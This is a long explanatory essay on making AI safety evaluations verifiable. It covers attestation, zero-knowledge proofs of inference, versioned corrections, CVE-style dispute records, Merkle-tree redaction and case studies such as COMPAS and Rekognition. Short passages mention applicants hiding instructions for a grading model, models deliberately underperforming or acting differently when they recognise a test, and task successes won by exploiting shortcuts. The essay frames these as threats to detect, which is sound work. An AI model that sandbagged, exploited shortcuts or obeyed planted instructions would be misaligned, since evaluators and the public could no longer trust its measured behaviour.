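Bicakci considers six threats. Applicants might learn to game the model or hide instructions to it in their documents. Insiders might change a score afterwards, use the wrong model or rules, or alter an application before the model reads it. A cloud company might read the agency's secrets. The cleaning software removes hidden text but reports anything suspicious, and the two hashes let an auditor check whether it removed something important.

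An AI evaluator who used a model as the grader could produce 4,000 of these bundles, and the lab could use the hashes to check that the evaluator had graded the full text of each answer. But the bundles wouldn't show how many times the grader ran on each answer. An evaluator could grade every answer five times and keep only the bundle with the harshest grade for each, unless a registered plan prohibited this and someone counted the runs.

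Bicakci notes that the signature doesn't show that the scoring rules are sensible or that the model applies them without bias. An agency that maintains its own list of approved models has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) replaces the manufacturer's signature with mathematics. The lab publishes a commitment to its weights $W$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it then proves that

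$$y=F(W,x),$$

where $F$ is the model's calculation and $W$ is the set of weights in the commitment. Anyone can check the proof without seeing $W$.

Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation, thanks to shortcuts such as one for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose the lab states that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\5&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

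The checker picks a random number $z$, multiplies everything in the second column by it, and tests whether

$$13+16z=1\,(3+4z)+2\,(5+6z).$$

This holds for every $z$. If the lab had claimed 17 instead of 16, the two sides would be equal only at $z=0$, so a $z$ chosen at random from a huge range would almost certainly expose the error. In practice, software derives $z$ from a hash of the committed values, which forces the lab to fix its answer before it learns $z$. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this method to one multiplication in DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, where it needs on the order of 4 million products instead of the roughly 88 million that ordinary multiplication would take.

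### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove test scores for many kinds of model while keeping their weights hidden. The system proves each answer separately, and a further proof can combine them into a score without revealing the answers. The largest language model timed in the paper had 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and proving each token took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving 4,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take one machine about 70 years.

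*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes another early system, ZKAudit, which also covers training. The lab commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers agreed questions about both. The paper tests ZKAudit on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Checking a set of flower pictures for copyrighted images cost \$108, and estimating a film's ranking to within 5 percentage points, as a test for censorship, cost 42 cents. The proofs reveal the model's architecture, and they can't show whether anyone tampered with the data before the lab committed to it.

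Proofs for large language models still looked impractically slow in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, but that estimate assumed a separate 803-second proof for every token. One proof can cover a whole reply, because a single pass over the finished text computes the model's prediction at every position. Wang worked on a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, but timed only some of its parts. The multiplication mentioned above took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days.

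Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The company has released it as open source, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve's published measurements are for a Meta model, not Anthropic's Claude.

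| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Wang, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 204,138 seconds for one multiplication | Yes |
| Solberg, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

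Even if each of the 4,000 answers in the 400-prompt test took as much work to prove as a 4,096-token request, Solberg's system would prove them all in just over four days on one GPU, for \$256. But the system isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is five tests of this size.

FlashProve hides the weights. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup needs to read the same text. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg, who built the competing system, points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply someone has cut short will pass as complete.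 For example, FlashProve wouldn't detect that someone had removed a helpline number from the end of a reply.

Some methods save computation by checking only part of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and reports a run on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the lab commits to all the intermediate values and reveals a few of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which an older full proof took 388 seconds. The evidence from any one reply is weaker, and the lab has to disclose some of its weights each time. Full proofs take too much computation to run on every message to a popular chatbot but may be practical for an occasional audit, which is the use that *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends.

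### A proof about a copy of the model

Most of these proofs concern a modified copy of the model. AI companies run their models on numbers with fractional parts, but proof systems work with whole numbers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that simulating the usual arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, so researchers convert the model to whole numbers and prove what the converted version does.

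Solberg's converted 32-billion-parameter model preferred the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If each position were independent, the two would agree on a whole 20-token sentence only

$$0.863^{20}\approx 5\%$$

of the time. Average scores change much less. Two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a standard exam. A proof about the copy can therefore support a claim about an overall score reasonably well, but it can't establish that the original model gave a particular dangerous answer. For that, the lab would have to serve the converted model to the public.

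Song's design tries to prove what the real service did. The lab commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule that the service uses. Software records the calculation as the model answers, and a later proof checks random samples of that calculation, allowing for rounding. The complete proof that Song timed, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, used about 450 seconds of GPU time.

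The default settings would be far too loose for a dispute about harm, because a lab could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose the thresholds to catch companies that save money by swapping in a cheaper model, and states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the text. Those would include adding a helpline number to a dangerous answer. The current version also doesn't cover separate models, such as safety classifiers. If the lab's self-harm filter were one of these, the proof for prompt 212 would pass even if an engineer had turned the filter off.

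### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A lab could run an attested test on a cautious model and release a different model to the public. The result would be genuine, but it would not show how the released model behaves.

Schnabl and colleagues would close this gap by running the public service in an enclave too. Each reply would come with a signed statement linking the prompt and the answer to the tested model's hash and score. This is the strongest proposed link, and it would also settle whether the chatbot wrote a given answer, but the lab would have to run its whole service on enclave hardware.

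South and colleagues suggest challenges instead. The lab answers as usual, and a user who doubts an answer can later demand proof that it came from the model with the published hash. Suppose the lab secretly uses another model for 5% of requests. If users challenge 59 answers at random, the chance of hitting at least one from the wrong model is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{59}\approx 95\%.$$

The challenges should come from ordinary users, because a lab that recognises the evaluator's accounts could always route them to the tested model. The service and the proof system also have to agree closely enough that an honest lab can pass.

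In August 2026 a founder of Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center proposed a package of three measures for labs:

1. Publish a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's name, and run the model so that others can replay its answers exactly.
2. Run the safety tests reported at a model's release inside an enclave, and keep complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. Put an identical copy of the deployed model in *escrow*, meaning that somebody holds it under agreed conditions for release. The lab would commit to the release schedule in advance. For example, it might publish the model once public models already surpass it on every risk that the lab tracks.

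Until then, the lab could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs. The proposal is based on a practice from operating systems, where anyone can often rebuild the published software and compare hashes.

A published hash would make the lab's "another version" objection much easier to check. If the hash listed under the model's name differed between March and June, both sides would know something had changed. But the lab supplies the name, so the hash alone doesn't show which weights the server used. The hash would also have to cover the hidden instructions, the filters and the router that chooses between models.

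Escrow would let people check the link later. After the release, anyone could hash the model and replay the evaluator's saved requests. If the 4,000 answers matched word for word, the released model would almost certainly be the one that answered in March. An exact match would require the original software and settings, including the random numbers used for sampling, so these should go into escrow too. A public release could be years away, which may be too late for a family in court. In disputes, it might be better for the escrow holder to replay specific prompts on a court's order and keep the weights secret. The holder would need excellent security, because thieves could target its copy of the weights too.

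### Same weights, different behaviour

Proving that the tested model is the deployed one does not show that the test measures harm. If the evaluator's definition of danger wrongly includes a chatbot urging someone to give their pills to a friend, an enclave will repeat the mistake across all 4,000 answers. South and colleagues accept that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

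The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and nothing in their protocol prevents this. The weights have the same hash in the enclave and in public, but prompts that look artificial can draw more careful answers than a real conversation would. Evaluators can make their prompts more realistic, but they can't be sure the model won't recognise the test.

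Attested replies from the public service would at least narrow down the cause. Suppose volunteers sent the 400 prompts from their own accounts over several weeks and got dangerous answers far more often than the enclave had recorded. If the hashes matched and the gap was too large to be chance, the lab couldn't blame a different set of weights. Investigators could then compare the hidden instructions and filters, and if those matched too, test whether the model had reacted to signs of an evaluation.

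## Versioned reports, corrections and replies

Suppose the evaluator publishes the report on 9 June and the lab finds a mistake in it a week later. The only answer to prompt 87 graded as dangerous names a kind of pill, but only to tell the user to hand the packet to a friend, which the registered definition of danger excludes. The lab says the same of prompt 305, but the clinicians who graded the answers disagree. The count is now 30 of 400, or 7.5%, including the disputed prompt 305. The evaluator has to correct the figure without hiding what the report used to say, and the lab's objection to prompt 305 has to appear where readers will find it.

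### Changing a report without losing the old one

The quickest way to correct the report is to replace 31 with 30 on its web page, but this removes the original figure, and a newspaper that quoted 7.75% will seem to have misread the report. A web archive may have a copy of the old page, but only if it saved one before the change.

arXiv, the server where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, avoids this by numbering versions. Each paper has one permanent identifier, to which arXiv adds v1, v2 and so on. The plain identifier leads to the newest version, and the page lists the date of each one. An author who withdraws a paper adds a last version with a notice, and the earlier ones stay available. But arXiv doesn't make authors explain an ordinary revision, so a reader might have to compare two files line by line to discover that 31 became 30.

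Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, also accepts data and software. It gives each version its own DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the file's web address changes. A separate DOI always leads to the latest version. This would suit the transcripts because the lab could cite the exact version it had examined. Depositors can edit a record's description without creating a new version, so anything important belongs in the files.

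Neither site can do much for a reader who reopens a downloaded copy of version 1 months later. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, runs a service called Crossmark that puts a button on the article, including the downloaded copy. Clicking it shows whether the publisher has since reported a correction or retraction, but it can't show changes the publisher hasn't reported. A retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on the article, which normally stays online.

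Programmers mostly keep their versions in Git. Each saved version has a hash computed from the files, a message about the change and the previous version's hash, so the newest hash covers the whole history. The evaluator can still rebuild this history, as the lab can rebuild its hash chain, so that the version of 9 June appears to have contained 30 from the start. Only someone who copied the repository in June, or wrote down one of its hashes then, can prove that the history was changed. The evaluator should therefore put each version's hash in a public log on the day of publication. It should be a SHA-256 hash of the files, because Git has traditionally used SHA-1, an older method for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017.

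Version 2 also needs a dated note near the top, which could read:

> 23 June. The answer to prompt 87 no longer counts as dangerous, because it named a method only to help the user avoid it. The lab reported this on 16 June. The rate falls from 7.75% to 7.5%, still above the registered threshold of 5%. The lab also disputes prompt 305, and its reply is attached.

Version 1 stays online with a link to version 2 at the top, so that anyone who follows an older reference to version 1 can see that a newer version exists.

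Changing a method takes more work than changing one count. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) praises METR for announcing the change and retesting models under the new setup when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. If METR had only added new scores to the old list, readers couldn't have known whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

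### Details that let others attack a report

Critics need a specific claim to respond to. If an evaluator reports only that "a popular chatbot" gave dangerous advice, the lab can't show that the evaluator used the wrong settings, and other researchers can't repeat the test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of context for evaluation reports: who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the result. The paper also scores 20 reports, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside bodies, to see what they leave out. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

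Of the 20 reports, 18 acknowledged some limitations and 12 described the evaluators' expertise. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access, computing power or time, and 5 offered the public a way to send corrections. None stated what would make the result out of date, such as further training of the model.

The weakest scores concerned how the evaluators were selected, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only three reports disclosed anything about this, all from companies that had built the model, and the details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. The seven reports from outside bodies, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, all scored zero. The sample is small and practice may have improved since, but outside evaluators who want labs to be open would have a stronger case if they disclosed the same information about themselves.

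OpenAI's guidance is more useful on technical matters. OpenAI recommends that a report state which of three claims it supports: what a system can do at its best, how it compares with other systems, or how well its safeguards withstand attack. The report should also give the model, its settings, the surrounding software, the safeguards, the budget, and the checks for anything that could distort the score. These details can change a result substantially. In one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting shortcuts.

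The guidance has two gaps that matter for claims of harm. Its list of required details doesn't include the evaluator's funding, selection or ties to the lab. And OpenAI says in a footnote that it hasn't tried to settle how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, which is what the 400 prompts measure. An evaluator could take the technical items from OpenAI and the rest from *Audit Cards*:

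| What the report states | In the 400-prompt test | A challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least one dangerous answer in ten attempts, for 7.5% of these prompts | "The headline treats this as the risk for ordinary users" |
| System | Model identifier, route, account type, filters as far as known | "Teenagers' accounts have another filter" |
| Budget | 4,000 requests, with one retry after a technical error | "Real users don't ask ten times" |
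| Access | An ordinary paid account, with no help from the lab | "The evaluator couldn't see the hidden instructions" |
| Money and ties | Funders, past work for the lab or its rivals, any contract | "A competitor paid for this" |
| Expiry | The result lapses when the lab replaces the model | "The evaluator still advertises a result that has lapsed" |
| Corrections | An address, and a promised time for a reply | "I reported the error in June and nobody answered" |

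Some of these challenges would hurt the evaluator, but they are easier to answer than a general suspicion of bias because a third party can look at the funding or the retry rule and decide how much it matters.

### Disputed records of software flaws

People in software security have kept accusations together with the replies to them for more than two decades. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a number and a short record. Nearly 500 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, issue the numbers, and many of them are suppliers who write the records for flaws in their own products. This is roughly equivalent to an AI lab keeping the register of its own failures. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, joined the scheme and wrote in *a CVE dispute* that joining meant "No more bogus CVEs."

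Suppliers can't veto a CVE number, though. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the supplier usually gets the first chance to issue one. If it refuses, or says nothing for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw exists. If the Root decides that it does, it must have another organisation issue the number within another 72 hours. Since August 2026, a supplier that accepts requests only on terms that restrict publication loses its first chance. When an authority can't decide after a good-faith effort, the rules favour issuing a number so that people can discuss the problem under one name. In one case described in the CVE Board's minutes, a vendor and the organisation representing a researcher couldn't agree that a flaw existed, and the researcher's side eventually published the record.

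Anyone who thinks a record is wrong can dispute it. The procedure that the CVE Program (2022) adopted works like this:

1. The objector sends the authority that issued the record a written reason, with evidence.
2. The authority acknowledges it within three business days, and normally decides within five more.
3. If it accepts the objection, it changes the record. If not, it tells the objector in writing.
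4. Either way, an objector who is still unhappy can appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root. A Council of Roots may take the case after that, and its decision is final.
5. If the appeal finds the objection valid but the authority won't change the record, another authority marks the record "disputed" and adds the reason.

Users complained that the process was a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). The programme revised the policy in July 2025 to make it clearer.

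The disputed mark is the feature most worth copying. A disputed record stays public under the same number, and the current rules require every programme member that displays the record to show the mark and the explanation. The mark can be temporary or permanent. *Rejection* is a separate outcome for records that describe no real flaw or duplicate another record, and it also requires a published explanation.

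Few CVE records are marked disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) reports 120 among the 40,480 records with 2025 numbers, or 0.3%. Another 18 had been disputed and then rejected. For 2024, 105 were marked disputed and 82 had been disputed and then rejected, so rejection after a dispute isn't always unusual. These counts had to come from a Git copy of the database because a CVE record has no easily visible history of its changes. They may miss disputes that ended with the record corrected and the mark removed.

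A low number of disputes could mean that most records are sound, or that objecting is too much trouble. Critics quoted by SecurityBrief US lean towards the second explanation and say that many software maintainers fix the supposed bug because that takes less effort than contesting it. The dispute mark also doesn't show whether anybody has independently tested the claim. The CVE Board has discussed a separate label to show this.

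In the evaluator's report, prompt 305 would stay in the count, marked "disputed", with the lab's reason and the clinicians' answer. A second label could show whether anyone outside has graded the same transcript. The evaluator should ask for a reason specific to each prompt, because otherwise the lab could dispute all 30 with a single sentence. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reports that since May 2026 six suppliers, including Microsoft and Cisco, have been able to add to published records their own statements about how a flaw affects their products. A lab could similarly sign its reply and register it in the log of findings, so that the evaluator couldn't shorten it or attribute a weaker argument to the lab.

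### Incidents and flaws in AI systems

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes it as inspired by CVE. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) distinguishes a *report*, such as a news article or court filing, from an *incident*, the database's own short account of an event. Editors keep a report's wording intact but can revise the incident's title and description. They add a later lawsuit, correction or apology to the same incident instead of creating a new one.

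The database's editors record allegations and don't rule on them. If a company settles without admitting anything, they keep writing "allegedly". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they should revise the entry to reflect the doubt, and may have to reclassify or remove it. They can attach a *response*, which the guide defines as a concrete action such as a recall, an investigation or a refund. A denial alone from a lab doesn't fit that definition, though an editor could probably attach it as another report.

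Readers can't count on seeing how an entry has changed. The guide tells editors to correct errors openly and to leave a note if they change which events an incident covers, but dated notes about later developments are optional. Editors can also merge two records for the same company or product, and the database then redirects the retired number to the remaining record. Editors can't undo a mistaken merge with the ordinary tools. A log of hashes would make these edits easier to detect.

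The 400-prompt test wouldn't count as an incident, because the guide excludes failures that stay inside testing. It might enter the database as an *issue*, a harm that has yet to occur. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better way to report such findings, a standard AI flaw report adapted from software security practice. The form includes identifiers for the report and the reporter, the system's version, the times involved, a description of the flaw, the policy it seems to violate and the report's status. The paper also proposes that labs promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and that a shared centre pass reports to every company affected, since one weakness often appears in several models.

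The status field resembles a CVE record's tags, but the form doesn't determine who may change it. If only the lab can mark a flaw "fixed", the evaluator needs the right to mark that status as disputed. For the chatbot, the natural way to test the fix would be to write new prompts from the registered recipe and send them to the supposedly fixed version.

### Removing paragraphs provably

Parts of a report may have to stay private. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Labs sometimes also have a contractual right to request cuts. A black bar shows that something was removed, but not whether the publisher has altered the text around it. A hash of the whole report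 doesn't help, because removing even one word changes the hash.

The solution is to hash every paragraph separately. Suppose the report has six:

1. A summary.
2. The method.
3. One dangerous answer, quoted in full.
4. The counts.
5. A volunteer tester's account, which mentions their own illness.
6. The limitations.

The evaluator wants to publish it without paragraphs 3 and 5. Before publication, they choose a random value $r_i$ of 32 bytes for each paragraph $p_i$ and compute

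$$L_i=\text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x00}\,\|\,r_i\,\|\,p_i).$$

They combine the six results in a Merkle tree, as a certificate log does:

$$N_{12}=\mathrm{node}(L_1,L_2),\quad N_{34}=\mathrm{node}(L_3,L_4),\quad N_{56}=\mathrm{node}(L_5,L_6),$$

$$R=\mathrm{node}\big(\mathrm{node}(N_{12},N_{34}),\,N_{56}\big).$$

The root $R$ and the number of paragraphs go into the public log. The published report contains paragraphs 1, 2, 4 and 6 with their random values. It replaces paragraphs 3 and 5 with $L_3$ and $L_5$ and gives a short reason for each cut.

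A reader's software hashes the four published paragraphs to get $L_1$, $L_2$, $L_4$ and $L_6$. It takes $L_3$ and $L_5$ from the gaps, rebuilds the tree and compares the result with $R$. If they match, the four paragraphs are exactly the ones behind the logged root, in their original positions, and the missing text was in the third and fifth. If the evaluator had changed 31 to 30 in paragraph 4, $L_4$ would be different and the check would fail. The random values and the two hashes add only

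$$4\times32+2\times32=192\text{ bytes}$$

to the report.

Each paragraph needs its own random value. If the whole report shared one, publishing paragraph 1 would reveal it, and the lab could then test guesses about a short unpublished paragraph against that paragraph's hash.

The log entry has to include the number of paragraphs because a hash can stand for a whole branch of the tree. Without that number, an evaluator who cut paragraphs 5 and 6 could publish only $N_{56}$ and present it as the hash of one missing paragraph, hiding the removal of the limitations.

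The check shows where text was removed, but not how much was removed or whether the cuts were justified. If the lab suspects that paragraph 3 originally included a helpline number, the evaluator can privately give $p_3$ and $r_3$ to a judge or a second evaluator, who can confirm that the two produce $L_3$, read the paragraph and report whether the number is there.

### Permanent records and text that has to go

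After an ordinary error is corrected, the old version can stay online with a notice, so that readers can see how the mistake happened and whether it affected anything else. A false accusation against a named employee, a stranger's medical history or a working method of self-harm needs to be taken down, because leaving it up does damage that a warning at the top of the page doesn't undo.

If a log holds only hashes, the publisher can delete a report's text. The hash then shows only that the evaluator recorded something on a certain date. Nobody can use it to decide whether the finding was right, so the lab can't show that the report was unfair to it, nor can the evaluator defend the report.

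An evaluator could also use privacy as a pretext for removing a report that turned out badly. Zenodo replaces a deleted record with a page, and an evaluator could do the same, giving the date, the reason and who requested the removal. But outsiders can't verify the reason once the text is gone. A court or a library could hold a sealed copy to resolve later disputes. That copy might leak, however, and a person with a legal right to have their data erased may not accept that keeping it in a sealed copy counts as erasure.

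Deletion also works badly for text that has already been published. If paragraph 5 appeared on 9 June with its random value $r_5$, anyone who saved both can recompute $L_5$ years later and use the rest of the tree to prove that the volunteer's medical details are genuine. Without that proof, a leaked paragraph might be a forgery. An evaluator who withheld the paragraph from the start can avoid this by destroying the text and $r_5$ together.

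Decisions about personal and dangerous material therefore have to be made before the first version is published. It is safer still not to collect personal details that the finding doesn't need. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter "elderly scam victims" rather than the name of a victim whose identity adds nothing to the incident, so there is no name to delete later.

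## Disputes over what the evidence shows

Even the most careful record-keeping by the evaluator would not settle the dispute over prompt 305, because the lab and the clinicians have read the same answer and disagree about what it means. Some real disputes are almost entirely about interpretation. In others, the two sides argue about settings, unreported attempts, or logs that only one of them can read.

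### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and published these counts:

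| Outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new charge, score below 5 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new charge, score of 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| New charge, score below 5 | 532 | 461 |
| New charge, score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who didn't reoffend, 805 had a score of 5 or more. ProPublica reported this as a false positive rate of 44.9%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a score below 5, was lower for Black defendants (28.0%) than for white defendants (47.7%). ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

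Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, accused ProPublica of statistical errors and used the same data to calculate a different measure, the share of people with high scores who went on to reoffend. This *positive predictive value*, or PPV, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A high score therefore meant nearly the same thing to a judge whichever group the defendant came from, which Northpointe considered fair.

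The two groups also had different *base rates*. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones faced new charges. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what follows. Suppose a share $p$ of a group of $N$ people reoffend, and the tool misses a share FNR of them. It then correctly flags $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ people. For each correct flag there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

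$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 195 of them. Those 195 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 325 people in all, including 130 who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 130 out of 300, or 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4. The tool flags 156 of the 240 people who reoffend and 104 of the 360 who don't, so the false positive rate is 29%.

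The tool treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's measure and very differently by ProPublica's, and no adjustment can fix this without making something else worse. Lowering the 43% to 29% at the same PPV would mean missing 57% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, up from 35%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time. A score can't satisfy both kinds of fairness at once unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

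The identity is only a partial defense of COMPAS, because different base rates account for only part of the gap in false positive rates. If the program had missed white reoffenders only as often as it missed Black ones, and nothing else had changed, the white false positive rate would have been about 32%, not 23.5%. Moreover, "reoffending" here means facing a new charge, so if the police watch one group more closely, the base rates will reflect that.

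ProPublica published its data and code, which let others pursue this argument and check for mistakes. Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did. The error raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

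Nobody had the authority to decide which measure was right. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, let judges keep considering COMPAS scores if they also received a written warning that some studies had raised questions about race. Northpointe never published its formula, but this hardly affected the dispute because anyone could compare the scores with what happened later. Of the five questions, only inference was seriously in dispute.

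### Amazon Rekognition and the right threshold

Amazon Rekognition is a service that compares faces in photographs. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, for \$12.33. The service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

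Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and the customer sets the threshold above which it reports a match. The ACLU had used the default, 80%. Amazon replied that it advised police to use at least 95%, and a day later Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud division, gave the figure as 99%. Wood said that when Amazon compared members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at the 99% threshold, it got no false matches. He also complained that the ACLU hadn't published its data or its method in detail.

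That was a reasonable complaint, but outsiders couldn't inspect Amazon's test in detail either. The two tests used different photographs as well as different thresholds, so comparing them couldn't show how many of the 28 false matches a stricter threshold would have removed. A stricter threshold also misses more genuine matches, which a count of false matches doesn't include. The ACLU's result looks alarming as a share of the members (5.2%) but trivial as a share of the 13.4 million comparisons (roughly two per million).

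How police actually used the software mattered more. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo that it didn't use a confidence threshold. Officers saw the most likely matches and judged them for themselves. If so, Amazon's answer described how it thought the product should be used, and the ACLU's test may have been closer to how at least one customer used it.

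*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested how well several companies' products could tell women from men. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified the gender of about 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that the test covered facial *analysis*, a different feature from facial *recognition*, and that the researchers had used an outdated version. They had tested Rekognition in August 2018, and Amazon released an update that November. Amazon said its own test of the newer version found no significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups.

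Both objections were true, but neither showed that the audit was wrong about the version it tested in August. Amazon controlled which versions remained available, so outsiders couldn't compare the old and new ones on the same faces.

The dispute ended without a resolution. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, Amazon stopped selling Rekognition's face comparison to police for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. Much of the argument was about origin, meaning which version and settings produced each number. Whether a default setting fairly tests a product that police use is instead a question of inference.

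### X Corp. v. Media Matters

On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the American media, published an article with screenshots of advertisements from Apple, IBM, Oracle and others beside pro-Nazi posts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Several large advertisers suspended their spending. On 20 November X Corp., which runs the network, sued Media Matters and the article's author, Eric Hananoki, in federal court in Texas.

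In its complaint, X confirmed from its server logs that the advertisements had appeared where the screenshots showed them, but it used the same logs to attack how Hananoki had obtained the screenshots. According to X, the account followed only 30 others, all fringe figures or large brands, and its user scrolled and refreshed until it had been shown 13 to 15 times as many advertisements an hour as a typical user. X said that for three of the advertisers, no other account was shown the pairing, and that fewer than 50 of the 5.5 billion advertisements shown that day had appeared beside the posts in the article.

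This is another form of the complaint about selective prompts. The screenshots prove that X's safeguards could fail, but alone they can't show how often. A reader who took the article to mean that ordinary users regularly saw such pairings would have learned something important from the logs.

But X's figure has a similar weakness, because it covers only the posts in the article. There were surely other extremist posts on X that day, and an advertiser would want to know how many advertisements appeared beside those. X chose which figure to take from its logs, and neither Media Matters nor the public could run a different query. A fairer count would start with a random sample of extremist posts chosen by a third party, and X would then have to supply the number of advertisements shown beside each.

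In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't confirm X's account of its logs. The logs also couldn't show why the advertisers left. The day before the article appeared, X's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly endorsed an antisemitic post, and some advertisers might have left over that alone.

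If Hananoki had published a full recording of the session, with the list of followed accounts and the number of refreshes, X would have had little to reveal, and readers could have judged the method from the start. The dispute was first about whether each side's account was complete, and then about what could be inferred from the evidence.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

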